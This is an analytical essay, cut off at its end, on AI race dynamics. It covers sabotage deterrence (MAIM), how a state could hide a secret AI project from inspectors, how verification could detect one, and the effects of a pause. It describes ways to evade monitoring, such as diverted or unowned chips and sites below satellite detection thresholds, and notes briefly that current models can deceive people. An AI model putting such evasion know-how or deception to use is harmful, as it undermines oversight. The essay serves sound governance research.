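A mistaken belief that the United States had a secret biological weapons programme may also have encouraged the Soviet Union to run one. President Nixon ended the American programme in 1969, but people who worked in the Soviet programme later said they had assumed it continued in secret. They may have made up this excuse afterwards, but if they did believe it, their mistake contributed to Biopreparat, the largest hidden biological weapons programme ever discovered.

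### A model of cutting corners

These cases show that people can race against a rival who isn't racing. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model that helps explain why this is dangerous in itself.

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum called µ (mu), and each team chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. A winner that chose 0.7 has a 30% chance of disaster.

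If the winner's AI works, the winner gets a payoff of 1 and each loser gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. In a disaster, everyone gets 0. A team doesn't care who wins if enmity is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if enmity is 1. Each team picks the safety level that is best for it, given what the others choose.

Suppose two teams with an enmity of 1 know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by 0.3. The leader can choose a safety level of 0.3 without being overtaken, because the other team could match it only by giving up every precaution, which would guarantee a disaster. If the leader chose 0.4, the other team could win with a safety level just under 0.1, and it would prefer that slim chance of success to losing. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1, so a larger lead lets it be more careful.

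The formulas in Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster for two teams. The larger µ is, the more ability matters relative to recklessness in deciding the winner.

| | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Enmity 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 1, µ = 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
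| Enmity 0.5, µ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest in every row, because no team knows that it is behind and needs to gamble. With bitter rivals, open knowledge is often the most dangerous, since two teams may discover that they are almost level. In the last row, where enmity is low and ability counts for little, open knowledge is safer than private knowledge. More competitors usually increase the danger. With five teams instead of two, the 50% in the first row rises to 80%.

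The same formulas can describe an imaginary rival. With µ at 1, a team that knew it was alone would choose complete safety. If it wrongly believed it had one bitter rival, and didn't know its own capability or the rival's, it would choose a safety level of 0.5 and run a 50% risk of disaster.

### When it helps to know a rival's progress

In that model the highest score always wins, which leaves no room for luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, keep the choice between safety and speed, limit the race to two states, and let the weaker one sometimes win. If the states' scores are k₁ and k₂, the first state's chance of winning is

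exp(m × k₁) ÷ (exp(m × k₁) + exp(m × k₂)).

The number m measures how decisive a small lead is. If one state is ahead by 0.2, its chance of winning is about 55% when m is 1 and about 88% when m is 10. Cutting corners is therefore hardly worthwhile when m is 1 but very tempting when m is 10.

Learning about a rival can then either reduce or increase the danger. States that find they are far apart compete less, because the one behind has little to gain from recklessness, while those that find they are close cut their precautions to get ahead. In the main example in Emery-Xu and colleagues, open knowledge is safer than private knowledge until m reaches about 6, where a lead of 0.2 gives a 77% chance of winning, and riskier above that. This suggests that governments should be more open about their progress early on, when luck matters a lot, and more careful near the finish.

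Emery-Xu and colleagues think the Soviet Union might have prevented the missile race by credibly showing how few missiles it had. Their account of that race also relies on Ellsberg, so it doesn't independently confirm his. Khrushchev had a reason not to show how few there were, since he was bluffing to hide a weakness. The model fits the two historical cases only loosely, because its states know that a rival is racing, even if they may not know how capable it is, whereas the Americans were wrong about whether their rivals were racing.

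*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) includes opposing views on whether speed would help. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, thinks the most dangerous time is the period before advanced AI arrives, when governments cannot tell what their rivals have. A faster race would shorten that period, if governments could see enough of each other's progress through published tests, the size of computing centres and similar signs. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, replies that speed itself makes developers careless. He notes that leading AI companies' own safety policies let them relax their safeguards if competitors do. Outside testers who once might have had months with a new model now often get days or weeks.

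The missile gap supports half of Kreps's argument. Uncertainty about how many missiles the Soviet Union had was dangerous, and better information ended that uncertainty. But the information came from satellites, and building more American missiles had done nothing to provide it.

### What carries over to misuse

In both models, a disaster is an accident that hurts every team equally and that no team wants. Misuse is different because somebody chooses the harm and expects to gain from it. Neither model includes a group like Aum Shinrikyo.

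The pressure to cut corners also applies to security, because protecting a dangerous technology from thieves takes time and money. Brundage thinks that leading AI companies are far from ready to stop a determined government from stealing their systems. Emery-Xu and colleagues examine a version of their model in which the loser's precautions matter as well as the winner's. Each state then benefits less from its own precautions, so both take fewer. This version describes theft better, because a spy can steal from whichever project has weaker security.

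The results about information carry over less well. A government can calm a rival by revealing how far it has got, but revealing how it got there helps anyone who wants to copy the work.

### Threatening to sabotage AI projects

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI executive Alexandr Wang proposed using fear of a rival to slow everyone down. They argue that no great power would let a rival be the only one with superintelligence, which is AI that far surpasses people at almost everything. Each would sabotage the other's project first, and if each expects this, neither has much reason to try. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

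The threatened attacks would escalate from spying and covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then to physical strikes on data centres and perhaps on other targets. Hendrycks suggests that the trigger should be a large number of AI systems doing AI research with no people involved. He and his co-authors also hope that the threat would give states the leverage to demand inspections. They reject the idea of a single government racing to a monopoly, because rivals could infiltrate or attack its project long before it was finished.

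AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that a state threatened with sabotage would have good reason to keep its work secret and to spread false information that understates its progress. Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* describes how the United States could resist the threat by protecting its data centres, making its progress hard to judge and promising massive retaliation. Nuclear history offers some support for the idea that threatened states hide their work. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981, and the following year Iraq began a secret magnetic enrichment programme that inspectors did not discover until 1991. Iraqi leaders already wanted nuclear technology, but the attack taught them not to rely on one large, visible reactor.

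Secrecy also makes mistakes more likely. Suppose a rival secretly rushes to build superintelligence in 5% of years, and spies detect 80% of these attempts but raise a false alarm in 10% of the other years. About 70% of alarms would then be false, and each false alarm could lead to an attack on a harmless project.

The sabotage might not work either. *Refining MAIM* (2025) was published by MIRI, a research institute that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. It notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises it describes, sabotage slowed AI projects without stopping them. The paper also argues that the proposal is circular, because a state needs inspections to know when a rival has crossed the line, but is supposed to get those inspections by threatening to punish a crossing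 it cannot yet see. If better security made covert sabotage impossible, states would be left with only missile strikes, a situation that *Against racing to AGI* (2025) calls dangerously unstable.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that poor visibility is a problem in any race to superintelligence, with or without their proposal. They say that the data centres such a project needs are too large and hot to bury easily, and that under most forecasts rivals would have months or years to react once AI takes over AI research. They add that a state that spent heavily on protecting its project would slow it down and reveal its intentions.

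Governments would spy on each other and consider sabotage even without an explicit threat. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes threats of sabotage as a possible default outcome but leaves open how stable they would be. AI companies now advertise their progress to attract customers and staff, but they would have much less reason to do so if an explicit threat meant that success invited an attack. The threat is therefore most useful against projects that cannot be hidden, and it encourages developers to look for ways to make them easier to hide.

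Other proposals try to make a rival's lead less frightening. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the AI industry more resilient, so that an attack on it would achieve less. That conflicts with MAIM, under which states are not supposed to protect their projects too well. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) combines resilience with mutual restraint and reassurance. MIRI would keep the threat of force but apply it much earlier, to making advanced chips or gathering them in large data centres, because outsiders can see those activities more easily.

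### If the rival is real

Secret rival projects sometimes exist, as Biopreparat and Iraq's enrichment programme showed, and a country that assumed there were none could lose badly. Advocates of speed add that a responsible leader could use its lead to set rules for everyone. Wildeford and Delaney, for example, note that a deal with China might deprive the United States of a chance to make the world "more liberal and democratic". The race models give this view some support, since a leader that is far ahead has room to take more precautions.

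The United States had such a lead from 1945 to 1949, when nobody else had an atomic bomb. In June 1946 it proposed that an international authority take over all dangerous nuclear work, and that no country be able to veto punishment for breaking the rules. It would give up its own bombs only once the controls were in place. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned first and distrusted an authority it expected the Americans to dominate. The talks failed, and the Soviet Union had its own bomb by 1949. Countries signed the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons only in 1968, when both superpowers had large arsenals and a shared interest in keeping other countries from getting the bomb.

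One failure does not prove that a lead is useless, because American leaders were half-hearted about sharing control and Stalin might have rejected any offer. Even so, the country in the lead has to persuade its rival to accept rules that preserve that country's advantage, when the rival can reasonably hope to catch up.

A country's lead depends on how far ahead of its rival it is, not on how early it finishes. The United States could extend its lead by working faster, or by guarding its discoveries so that rivals copy them more slowly. Better security extends the lead without making the dangerous technology arrive sooner.

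A government that speeds up because it fears a hidden rival should spend heavily on finding out whether the rival exists, and should decide in advance what evidence would make it slow down. The Manhattan Project began out of fear of a German bomb and employed 130,000 people. The Alsos Mission, which was tiny by comparison, found that Germany had no bomb, but by then hardly anyone was prepared to act on the finding.

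## How large could a secret AI project be, and how soon would it be found?

A modern Alsos Mission, sent to find out whether a rival had a secret AI project, would probably start by looking for computer chips. By early 2025 the largest AI supercomputers had more than 100,000 of them, cost billions of dollars and used as much power as a medium-sized city, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). The computing used to train the most notable models had grown about fourfold a year since 2010, so a project would need far more chips every year to keep up.

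### What an AI project needs

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory they need. Because there are so few suppliers, inspectors could follow each new AI chip from the factory to the data centre that installs it, according to *How to Catch a GPU*. Advanced chip factories are too large and complex to hide, so a secret project would depend on chips from known factories.

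Chips that companies have already sold are harder to account for. The research organisation Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. It identified which buildings house the chips for only 15% of the total. Most of the others are probably in ordinary commercial data centres, since Epoch AI used public sources and catalogued only large sites. But hundreds of thousands of chips, possibly millions, have no known owner.

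Analysts recognise a data centre in satellite images mainly by its cooling equipment. They can reliably find sites that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. Scher and Thiergart's 2025 survey, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, cites a 2023 estimate of about 500 data centres that large. Inspectors could visit 500 sites, though there are probably many more by now.

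Each year, chips also do about 1.6 times as much work per watt as the year before. After five years of that improvement, matching 100,000 H100s would take about 12 megawatts instead of 130. A system with as much computing power as the largest of early 2025 would then be barely large enough for satellites to find reliably.

A secret project also needs researchers. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of researchers matter to leading AI development. A government could track a group that size much more easily than it could watch every programmer. A halt in publishing like the one Flerov noticed among physicists would be less obvious in AI, because the leading companies already keep much of their research private.

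### What leaves little trace

Researchers can develop many of the ideas behind AI progress with very little hardware. Scher cites a study of the methods used in Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3, which found that researchers had developed about half of them with the computing power of fewer than eight H100 chips. Eight H100s draw around 10 kilowatts, about as much as a home charger for an electric car. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

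A secret team could develop promising methods on a few chips, but it would need a larger, more visible system to find out which ones worked well. Developers report that many ideas work on a small scale and then fail on a large one, and the benefits of some of the most important advances depend on scale.

A finished AI system is even easier to hide. Its weights, the numbers it learned in training, are a file that people can copy, and running a copy takes far less computing than training the original. For misuse by small groups, this matters more than secret data centres. A terrorist group doesn't need to train a leading model if it can steal one or download one that is good enough, and a search for large buildings would not detect this.

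AI may also reduce the number of people a secret project needs. Scher expects AI systems to do most, perhaps all, AI research within several years, which would leave fewer specialists who might reveal the project. Governments could monitor these systems more intrusively than human researchers, since that raises fewer legal and moral objections, but they could only monitor systems running on chips they knew about.

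### The terms of Plan A

The most detailed public attempt to estimate the size of a secret project is in *AI 2040*, a scenario released in July 2026 by the non-profit AI Futures Project. The group thinks that superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030, and its recommended course, Plan A, delays it to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the reasoning is that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down enough to prepare.

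In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to regulate AI together. They take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones, and move nearly all of them to data centres that both sides can audit. Companies keep training better systems in the early 2030s, under a capability limit that both countries raise at the same rate. In 2035 they pause development, with AI systems at about the level of the best human experts, and use those systems to study how to make more powerful ones safe. Development restarts in 2040.

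Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that the plan has to work even if each side cheats as much as it can. Guards would search people leaving the data centres for USB drives, and network connections would be so slow that sending out a model's weights would take decades. Each country could also threaten to destroy the other's chips if the deal broke down.

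Those measures protect only the chips that inspectors know about. Alexander reports that the planners expect to trace 98.5% of existing chips, because most are in enormous data centres and sales records should help them find others. They worry about what China might do with the remaining 1.5%.

### How many chips could China hide?

The AI Futures Project is 80% confident that China could collect between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing without the United States getting unambiguous evidence of cheating. This assumes a competent Chinese effort that starts diverting chips one year before the agreement. An 80% range normally leaves a 10% chance of a higher figure, so Alexander's 1.5% is close to a bad case and well above what the planners expect.

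Converting this share into a number of chips requires a forecast of the world's total, measured here in H100-equivalents (the processing performance of one H100). Plan A assumes a total of about 200 million at the start of 2029, which puts the range at 200,000 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents. The same group's earlier forecast, in AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, had the total growing by a factor of 2.25 each year to reach 100 million by December 2027.

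A discussion of the plan puts the median amount China might collect at 1.5 million, or about 0.75% of the total, before accounting for the chance that the project is discovered. The branch of the scenario in which China tries this uses a figure of about 500,000.

The table compares these estimates with other quantities. The figure for Colossus 2, a data centre owned by Elon Musk's company xAI, comes from *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* by the think tank IAPS. The paper gives it as 280,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips, which calculate at about the same speed as H100s. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's total computing power, and Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* estimates how much the US government could gather if it openly pooled the country's resources.

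| | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Enough to develop about half of the methods in two leading models | fewer than 8 |
| Smallest site that satellites reliably find | about 10,000 |
| xAI's Colossus 2, March 2026 | about 280,000 |
| Secret Chinese project in Plan A's scenario | about 500,000 |
| Median estimate of what China could divert | 1.5 million |
| All of China's computing | 2.8 million (1.8 to 4.8 million) |
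| Open US national project | 27 million |
| World total at the start of 2029, as Plan A assumes | 200 million |

The median secret project would be more than five times as large as Colossus 2 was in March 2026. But the world's stock of chips would have grown about tenfold by 2029, so the project's share would be equivalent to about 150,000 of today's 20 million chips, or roughly half of Colossus 2. The project could train models that would have led the world a few years earlier, but its legal rivals would have far more computing power. For some kinds of misuse, a model a few years behind the best may be good enough.

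### What chip smuggling suggests

The United States has restricted exports of leading AI chips to China since 2022, so smuggling gives a rough idea of how many chips can go missing. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and investigative reporting had revealed nearly 300,000, less than half the median estimate.

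Other records reveal much less. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, found 50 diverted shipments of restricted Nvidia chips worth about $13.4 million. At around $30,000 a chip, that is fewer than 500 chips. The group had only six months of government records and counted only chips named in the documents, so it says its findings almost certainly understate the trade.

Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips is about 3% of the world's leading chips, roughly twice the top of the AI Futures Project's range for a secret diversion. This suggests that the range may be too low, although the two figures measure different things. Smugglers had several years, while the AI Futures Project allows one, and American officials know that the smuggling happens even if they can't find every chip. Many of the smuggled chips are probably in ordinary commercial use, and Chinese companies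 would have to declare those under a treaty. But a government that wanted to hide some chips would still have a large stock with unreliable paperwork to draw on.

### How inspectors could look for a secret project

Scher's catalogue contains 28 ways of checking that nobody is doing forbidden AI research. Only eight are meant to detect secret projects, and whistleblowers come first among them. Defectors and stolen files were also the best source of information on secret weapons programmes. Scher suggests copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives people who report financial crimes 10–30% of the resulting penalties and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Governments could also offer asylum to a whistleblower's family. The 2025 survey rates human sources as highly feasible and estimates that they could be ready in under a year.

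Scher also lists interviews with researchers, searches of offices and computers, and sting operations against people willing to join or supply a secret project. Research tends to leave notes and experiment logs, so a search can turn up evidence once inspectors have a suspect, but finding the suspect is harder. Scher thinks AI research is harder to detect than past weapons programmes, because chips and data centres are its only inputs with a notable physical footprint and the research may need few of them.

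Suppliers can help reveal a secret data centre, since it needs many specialised components besides its chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends checking suppliers' public statements and private records for undeclared sites. Satellite and infrared images could help too, especially if inspectors can visit suspicious sites. According to the paper, a well-hidden site with strong security would still be hard to detect with these methods.

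| Method | How ready it is | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowers and spies | In use for other purposes; ready within a year | Small projects, which employ few people who might talk |
| Satellite images | In use | Sites below about 10 megawatts |
| Chip sales and supplier records | In use, but incomplete | Chips with no known owner |
| Short-notice inspections | The chemical weapons treaty allows them, but no country has ever requested one | Sites that nobody suspects |
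| Monitoring what declared chips do | One to two years of work, according to Plan A's supporters | Undeclared chips |
| AI review of research code | Similar tools exist, but developers would have to adapt them | Work outside declared organisations |
| Lie detection | Polygraphs exist but are unreliable; better tools need research | People who never come under suspicion |

The methods that need the most new technology are mostly for monitoring chips that a government has already declared. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would at first gather chips into monitored data centres. It suggests that a few years of research into chip security might let inspectors monitor chips anywhere, once manufacturers had built secure chips or modified old ones. Neither approach would find chips that their owners had withheld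 from the start.

*How to Catch a GPU* compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found that they pay more attention to supervising known facilities than to finding unknown ones. Yet as the amount of computing needed for a dangerous system falls, inspectors will lose the ability to find unknown facilities first. If inspectors can track every new chip, they need to search for unknown facilities only once, when the agreement begins.

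### How long would it take?

According to the draft treaty, inspectors can be expected to find large data centres within days or weeks, and sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents would be hard to hide. But it says the significant challenge is giving each country good reason to be confident that the other has no secret project, which gets harder as the permitted number of undeclared chips shrinks.

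The AI Futures Project thinks someone would very likely detect a secret project of 500,000 H100-equivalents, though it is less sure of this than of its other claims. By 2040 it expects to be very confident that none exists, because it assumes AI will have produced reliable lie detectors and ways to inspect computer systems without exposing private data, neither of which current technology offers.

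The group's estimates rely at least as much on a secret project being slow. One reader worked out from the scenario that the Chinese project would match top human experts only in 2043 and reach superintelligence in 2044. A project that takes 14 years has about a 4% chance of finishing undetected if outsiders have a 20% chance of finding it each year, and about a 23% chance if they have a 10% chance each year. For a project that takes only four years, the chances of finishing undetected are about 41% and 66%. Nobody has a record of past secret AI projects that could be used to estimate the yearly chance of detection.

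The scenario puts the chance of a secret project succeeding at less than 10% and concludes that China would not think it worth trying, according to a passage that a reader quotes on the AI Futures Project's blog. To succeed, a project has to both stay hidden and progress quickly enough. The estimate is compatible with a project having an even chance of never being found, since a 50% chance of staying hidden and a 15% chance of being fast enough would give a 7.5% chance of success.

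### Objections to the estimates

The reader who worked out those dates was baffled that a secret project would need more than ten years to do one year's work, since the agreement in the scenario takes effect about a year before somebody would otherwise have built superintelligence. The planners replied that progress depends on computing power, and that the secret project would have 500,000 H100-equivalents when the rest of the world had 200 million, about half of them devoted to AI research.

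This answer is reasonable but very uncertain. The secret project would have about one two-hundredth of the world's research computing, so if progress were proportional to computing, it would need 200 years. The planners must therefore assume that computing has diminishing returns or that the project gets help from elsewhere. Legal developers also repeat much of each other's work, which a single project would avoid. Small changes in these assumptions could change the project's finishing date by years, and an earlier finish would leave less time to find it.

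Other critics think better algorithms could make the number of hidden chips almost irrelevant. By one common estimate, a human brain does the equivalent of about a million billion calculations a second, and an H100 can do at least that many. If a program used chips as efficiently as the brain uses its cells, 1.5 million H100-equivalents could match more than a million people working around the clock. Estimates of the brain's computing power vary enormously, and nobody knows how to write such a program, but the example shows that a shortage of chips limits a project only while its methods are inefficient.

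The AI Futures Project replies that slowing the search for better algorithms is a major aim of Plan A. The plan lets AI improve mainly through more chips, which a secret project cannot copy. It would also require companies to publish their research, to discourage them from investing in ideas that rivals could use for free. A reader who had interviewed one of the planners said the planner accepted that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation. Alexander concedes that once a university's computers are enough to train a dangerous AI, no agreement can work without trust, because anyone could be hiding a few computers.

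A different objection supports the planners. One reader thought that most AI chips break after about five years of use. If so, a 14-year project would have to replace its whole stock nearly twice, and each new supply would give inspectors another chance to find the project. The reader did not remember the plan addressing this. Chip failure could make a long secret project considerably harder than the estimates imply, though chips that run less intensively may last longer.

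Another reader argued that China might cheat even with little hope of success, because the treaty would slow the United States in the meantime. But China would get that benefit by obeying the treaty. A secret project would help further only if it might succeed or if Chinese leaders wanted insurance against American cheating, and its discovery would put the American slowdown at risk. Insurance seems the more likely motive. Fear of being left behind has started secret programmes before, and the United States would have the same reason to withhold some chips.

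Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the scenario assumes the political change it depends on. The planners largely admit this. Each planner gives Plan A a 3–15% chance, and they estimate a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. A secret project that needed 14 years would therefore have a good chance of outlasting the inspections. It would then no longer have to hide, but it would be competing with legal developers who had many more chips and no longer had to hold back.

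## Would a pause in AI development make secret projects easier?

Plan A would stop AI development for five years, but factories would keep making chips, and researchers might still find ways to train AI with fewer of them. A secret project could gain more from those years than legal developers, who would be waiting. Before Plan A, people already worried that a pause would make AI more dangerous later, though at first they were concerned about a sudden jump in its abilities rather than secret projects.

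### The overhang argument

An overhang is a stock of unused inputs, such as computer chips, that would allow a sudden jump once development starts or resumes. In February 2023 Altman said that an early start on artificial general intelligence would probably lead to a slow transition, partly because there would be "less of a compute overhang".

Suppose the first such system takes 100,000 chips to train. If the world has only 200,000 suitable chips, the developer can only double the computing power before having to wait for factories to make more chips. If the world has 10 million, the developer could quickly train a successor with up to 100 times as much computing power, and so could a rival that had copied the method. On this argument, a pause moves the world towards the second situation.

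AI developers are the main reason the supply of chips is growing. This weakens the argument, which is strongest if the supply grows at the same rate whatever they do. By early 2024 Altman was looking for investors to expand chip production on an enormous scale, and the journalist Garrison Lovely objected that this undercut Altman's own case for haste (Lovely, in *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy*). Other AI companies also spent heavily, and by 2026 the world had about 20 million leading AI chips. ChatGPT's success had persuaded investors to pay for them, so the early start did much to enlarge the stock of chips it was supposed to keep small.

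The effect also depends on how a developer speeds up. Renting more of the existing chips uses up the overhang, while building new factories adds to it. Better algorithms also add to it, since they let every existing chip do more. A pause could even shrink the overhang by reducing demand, because companies barred from training larger models would have less reason to buy chips. They would still want chips to serve customers, so I expect the supply of chips would keep growing, but more slowly.

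Altman's other reason for wanting a slow transition, that people need time to learn from real systems, has held up better. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak to teach safety researchers much. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now wants to slow down because current models can deceive people and attack computer systems, so researchers have something to study. Both men run companies that would have lost a lot from a pause in 2023, but Amodei's point about weak models is fair.

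A secret project needs only enough chips to build a dangerous model, so its chance of success depends less on the size of the global chip overhang than on how many chips such a model takes and how quickly that number falls.

### How quickly computing needs fall

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* uses an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given capability to about a third each year. At that rate, a model that took 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have taken roughly 1,000 in 2024. The amount of computing a dollar buys also grows about 1.3-fold each year, so the cost falls even faster.

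A newer estimate is about sixfold a year. It comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who first had to find a way to compare old models with new ones. A test that defeats the old models is usually too easy for the new ones, so they combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. In their method, a model's score on a test depends on the gap between the model's capability, C, and the test's difficulty, D:

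score = σ(α × (C − D))

The function σ turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%, and α sets how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty scores 50%. Because many models took several of the same tests, the method can put models from different years on one scale. That scale can then be used to estimate how much less computing power a newer model needs to reach the same capability.

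A single scale of overall capability hides differences between skills. Claude models did better on a coding test than their overall capability predicted, and worse on a test that used images. So a dangerous skill could become cheap earlier or later than the average skill.

If the number of operations needed to train a given model falls sixfold each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 2.8 × 10^24 in two years, or 1/36 as many. The table converts operations into a number of chips by assuming that training lasts 100 days and that an H100 chip runs at 40% of its top speed.

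| Years from now | Operations, threefold a year | H100s | Operations, sixfold a year | H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 29,000 | 10^26 | 29,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 9,700 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 4,900 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3,200 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 800 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1,100 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 140 |

Satellites can reliably find sites with about 10,000 H100s. This training run would need fewer chips than that after about a year at the slower rate and about seven months at the faster one. The resulting model would only match today's model, but that may be enough for some kinds of misuse.

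The starting point in the table seems realistic, judging by Anthropic's figures. According to its chief science officer, most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that were more capable than any earlier model, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Kaplan thinks better algorithms have contributed most of the recent growth in capability, though computing power is still perhaps the most important resource for research.

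Rules that start at 10^26 operations can therefore miss powerful models. According to IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, says the company has recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls sixfold a year, a threshold ten times lower would cover models of that capability for about 15 months longer.

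### What a pause would have to stop

The sixfold rate comes from a period when companies were training ever larger models and working hard to make training more efficient. If a pause stopped only the largest training runs, most of that work could continue, because researchers can develop many new methods on a few chips.

A pause that also limited research would probably slow the fall in computing needs. Nobody could legally find out which ideas that work on a small scale also work on a large one. AI systems do a growing share of the research, so banning that use would remove a lot of labour. A secret project would also have fewer new ideas to copy. If these limits reduced the yearly improvement from sixfold to twofold, the training run in the table would need about 7,300 H100s after two years, instead of 800.

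It is hard to say which research a pause should cover. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. In the second stage, reinforcement learning teaches the model to solve problems and carry out tasks. Kaplan welcomed the idea but pointed out that pretraining loss does not depend on the second stage.

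Pretraining loss doesn't capture much of the improvement in OpenAI's models. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same pretraining loss, but they scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of an index based on Ho and colleagues' method. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss but scored only 137, so a limit on loss could have blocked it while allowing the more capable o3. These figures come from IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a news report on Kaplan's essay. If a government paused only pretraining, both secret and legal projects could keep improving their models through reinforcement learning.

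The more a secret project copies from the leading developers, the more it would lose if they stopped producing ideas. Chinese companies are about 6–7 months behind American ones and would be about 13–14 months behind if they could not learn from them, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*. They train on the outputs of American models, adopt methods that others have already shown to work, and pick up ideas from blog posts, spies and parties in San Francisco. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could slow down with less risk to its lead than people assume, because China would slow down as well.

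### Gan's model of a pause

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models these effects for two countries that agree to pause AI development. One country is six months ahead of the other. Both stop improving their AI's capabilities but continue safety research. The danger is that one of them secretly resumes capabilities work.

In the model, the follower improves through its own research and through diffusion, which means learning from the leader:

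follower's speed = own research + δ × gap

The gap is the difference in capability between the two countries, and δ is the share of it that diffusion closes each month. The follower moves quickly while the gap is wide because it has a lot to copy. As the follower gets closer, it has less to copy and has to rely on its own research.

For that reason a follower takes longer to catch a halted leader than the size of the lead suggests. In a simplified version where the follower's own research goes at a steady pace, the catch-up time is

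ln(1 + u) ÷ δ

where u is the speed of diffusion divided by the speed of the follower's own research when the leader stops. Suppose the gap is 100 points, diffusion closes 13.2% of it a month, and own research adds 3.4 points a month. At first the follower gains 16.6 points a month, which would close the gap in six months. But diffusion fades along the way, so it actually takes about twelve.

Gan assumes that the stock of chips doubles every six months even during the pause. Research speed rises with the square root of the computing used, so a project that starts two years into the pause can do its own research four times as fast. In the simplified example, the follower then gains 13.6 points a month from its own research instead of 3.4, and catches up in about five months. In Gan's full model, where research also speeds up as AI improves, catching up takes 5.74 months.

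So the time available to respond can halve even if the visible gap between the two countries stays the same. A government that checked only whether its rival's public models were still six months behind would not notice that it had less time.

In the model, if the leader alone halted completely, the follower would overtake it after 12 months. If the leader used 0.5% of its computing for capability research, the follower would overtake it after about 20 months. The leader could keep its lead by using a little under 1%, because the follower's research is only about 13% as fast as the leader's would be at the same capability and date.

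### When an agreement stops being worth the cost

Whether a pause lasts depends on whether each country would rather obey, cheat or race. Gan gives the outcomes these values for each country:

| Outcome | Value |
|---|---|
| It cheats and the other country does not respond in time | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other country advances | 0.6 |

The values combine the chance of avoiding a catastrophe, a country's share of control over advanced AI, and the cost of development. For example, Gan assumes a 10% chance of catastrophe if both countries pause and 40% if both race.

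A country that cheats gets 3.2 if it succeeds. If the other country finds out in time and restarts its own programme, the cheating country gets only 1.0. A country that obeys gets 2.5, so cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of timely discovery reaches about 32%, when its average result is also 2.5.

Inspectors find it harder to reach 32% as the response window shrinks. If they have six months to find a secret advance instead of twelve, they need about twice as much monitoring. Both countries have to pay for it, and neither will pay more than 1.5, the difference between pausing and racing. In Gan's example, the costs rise as follows:

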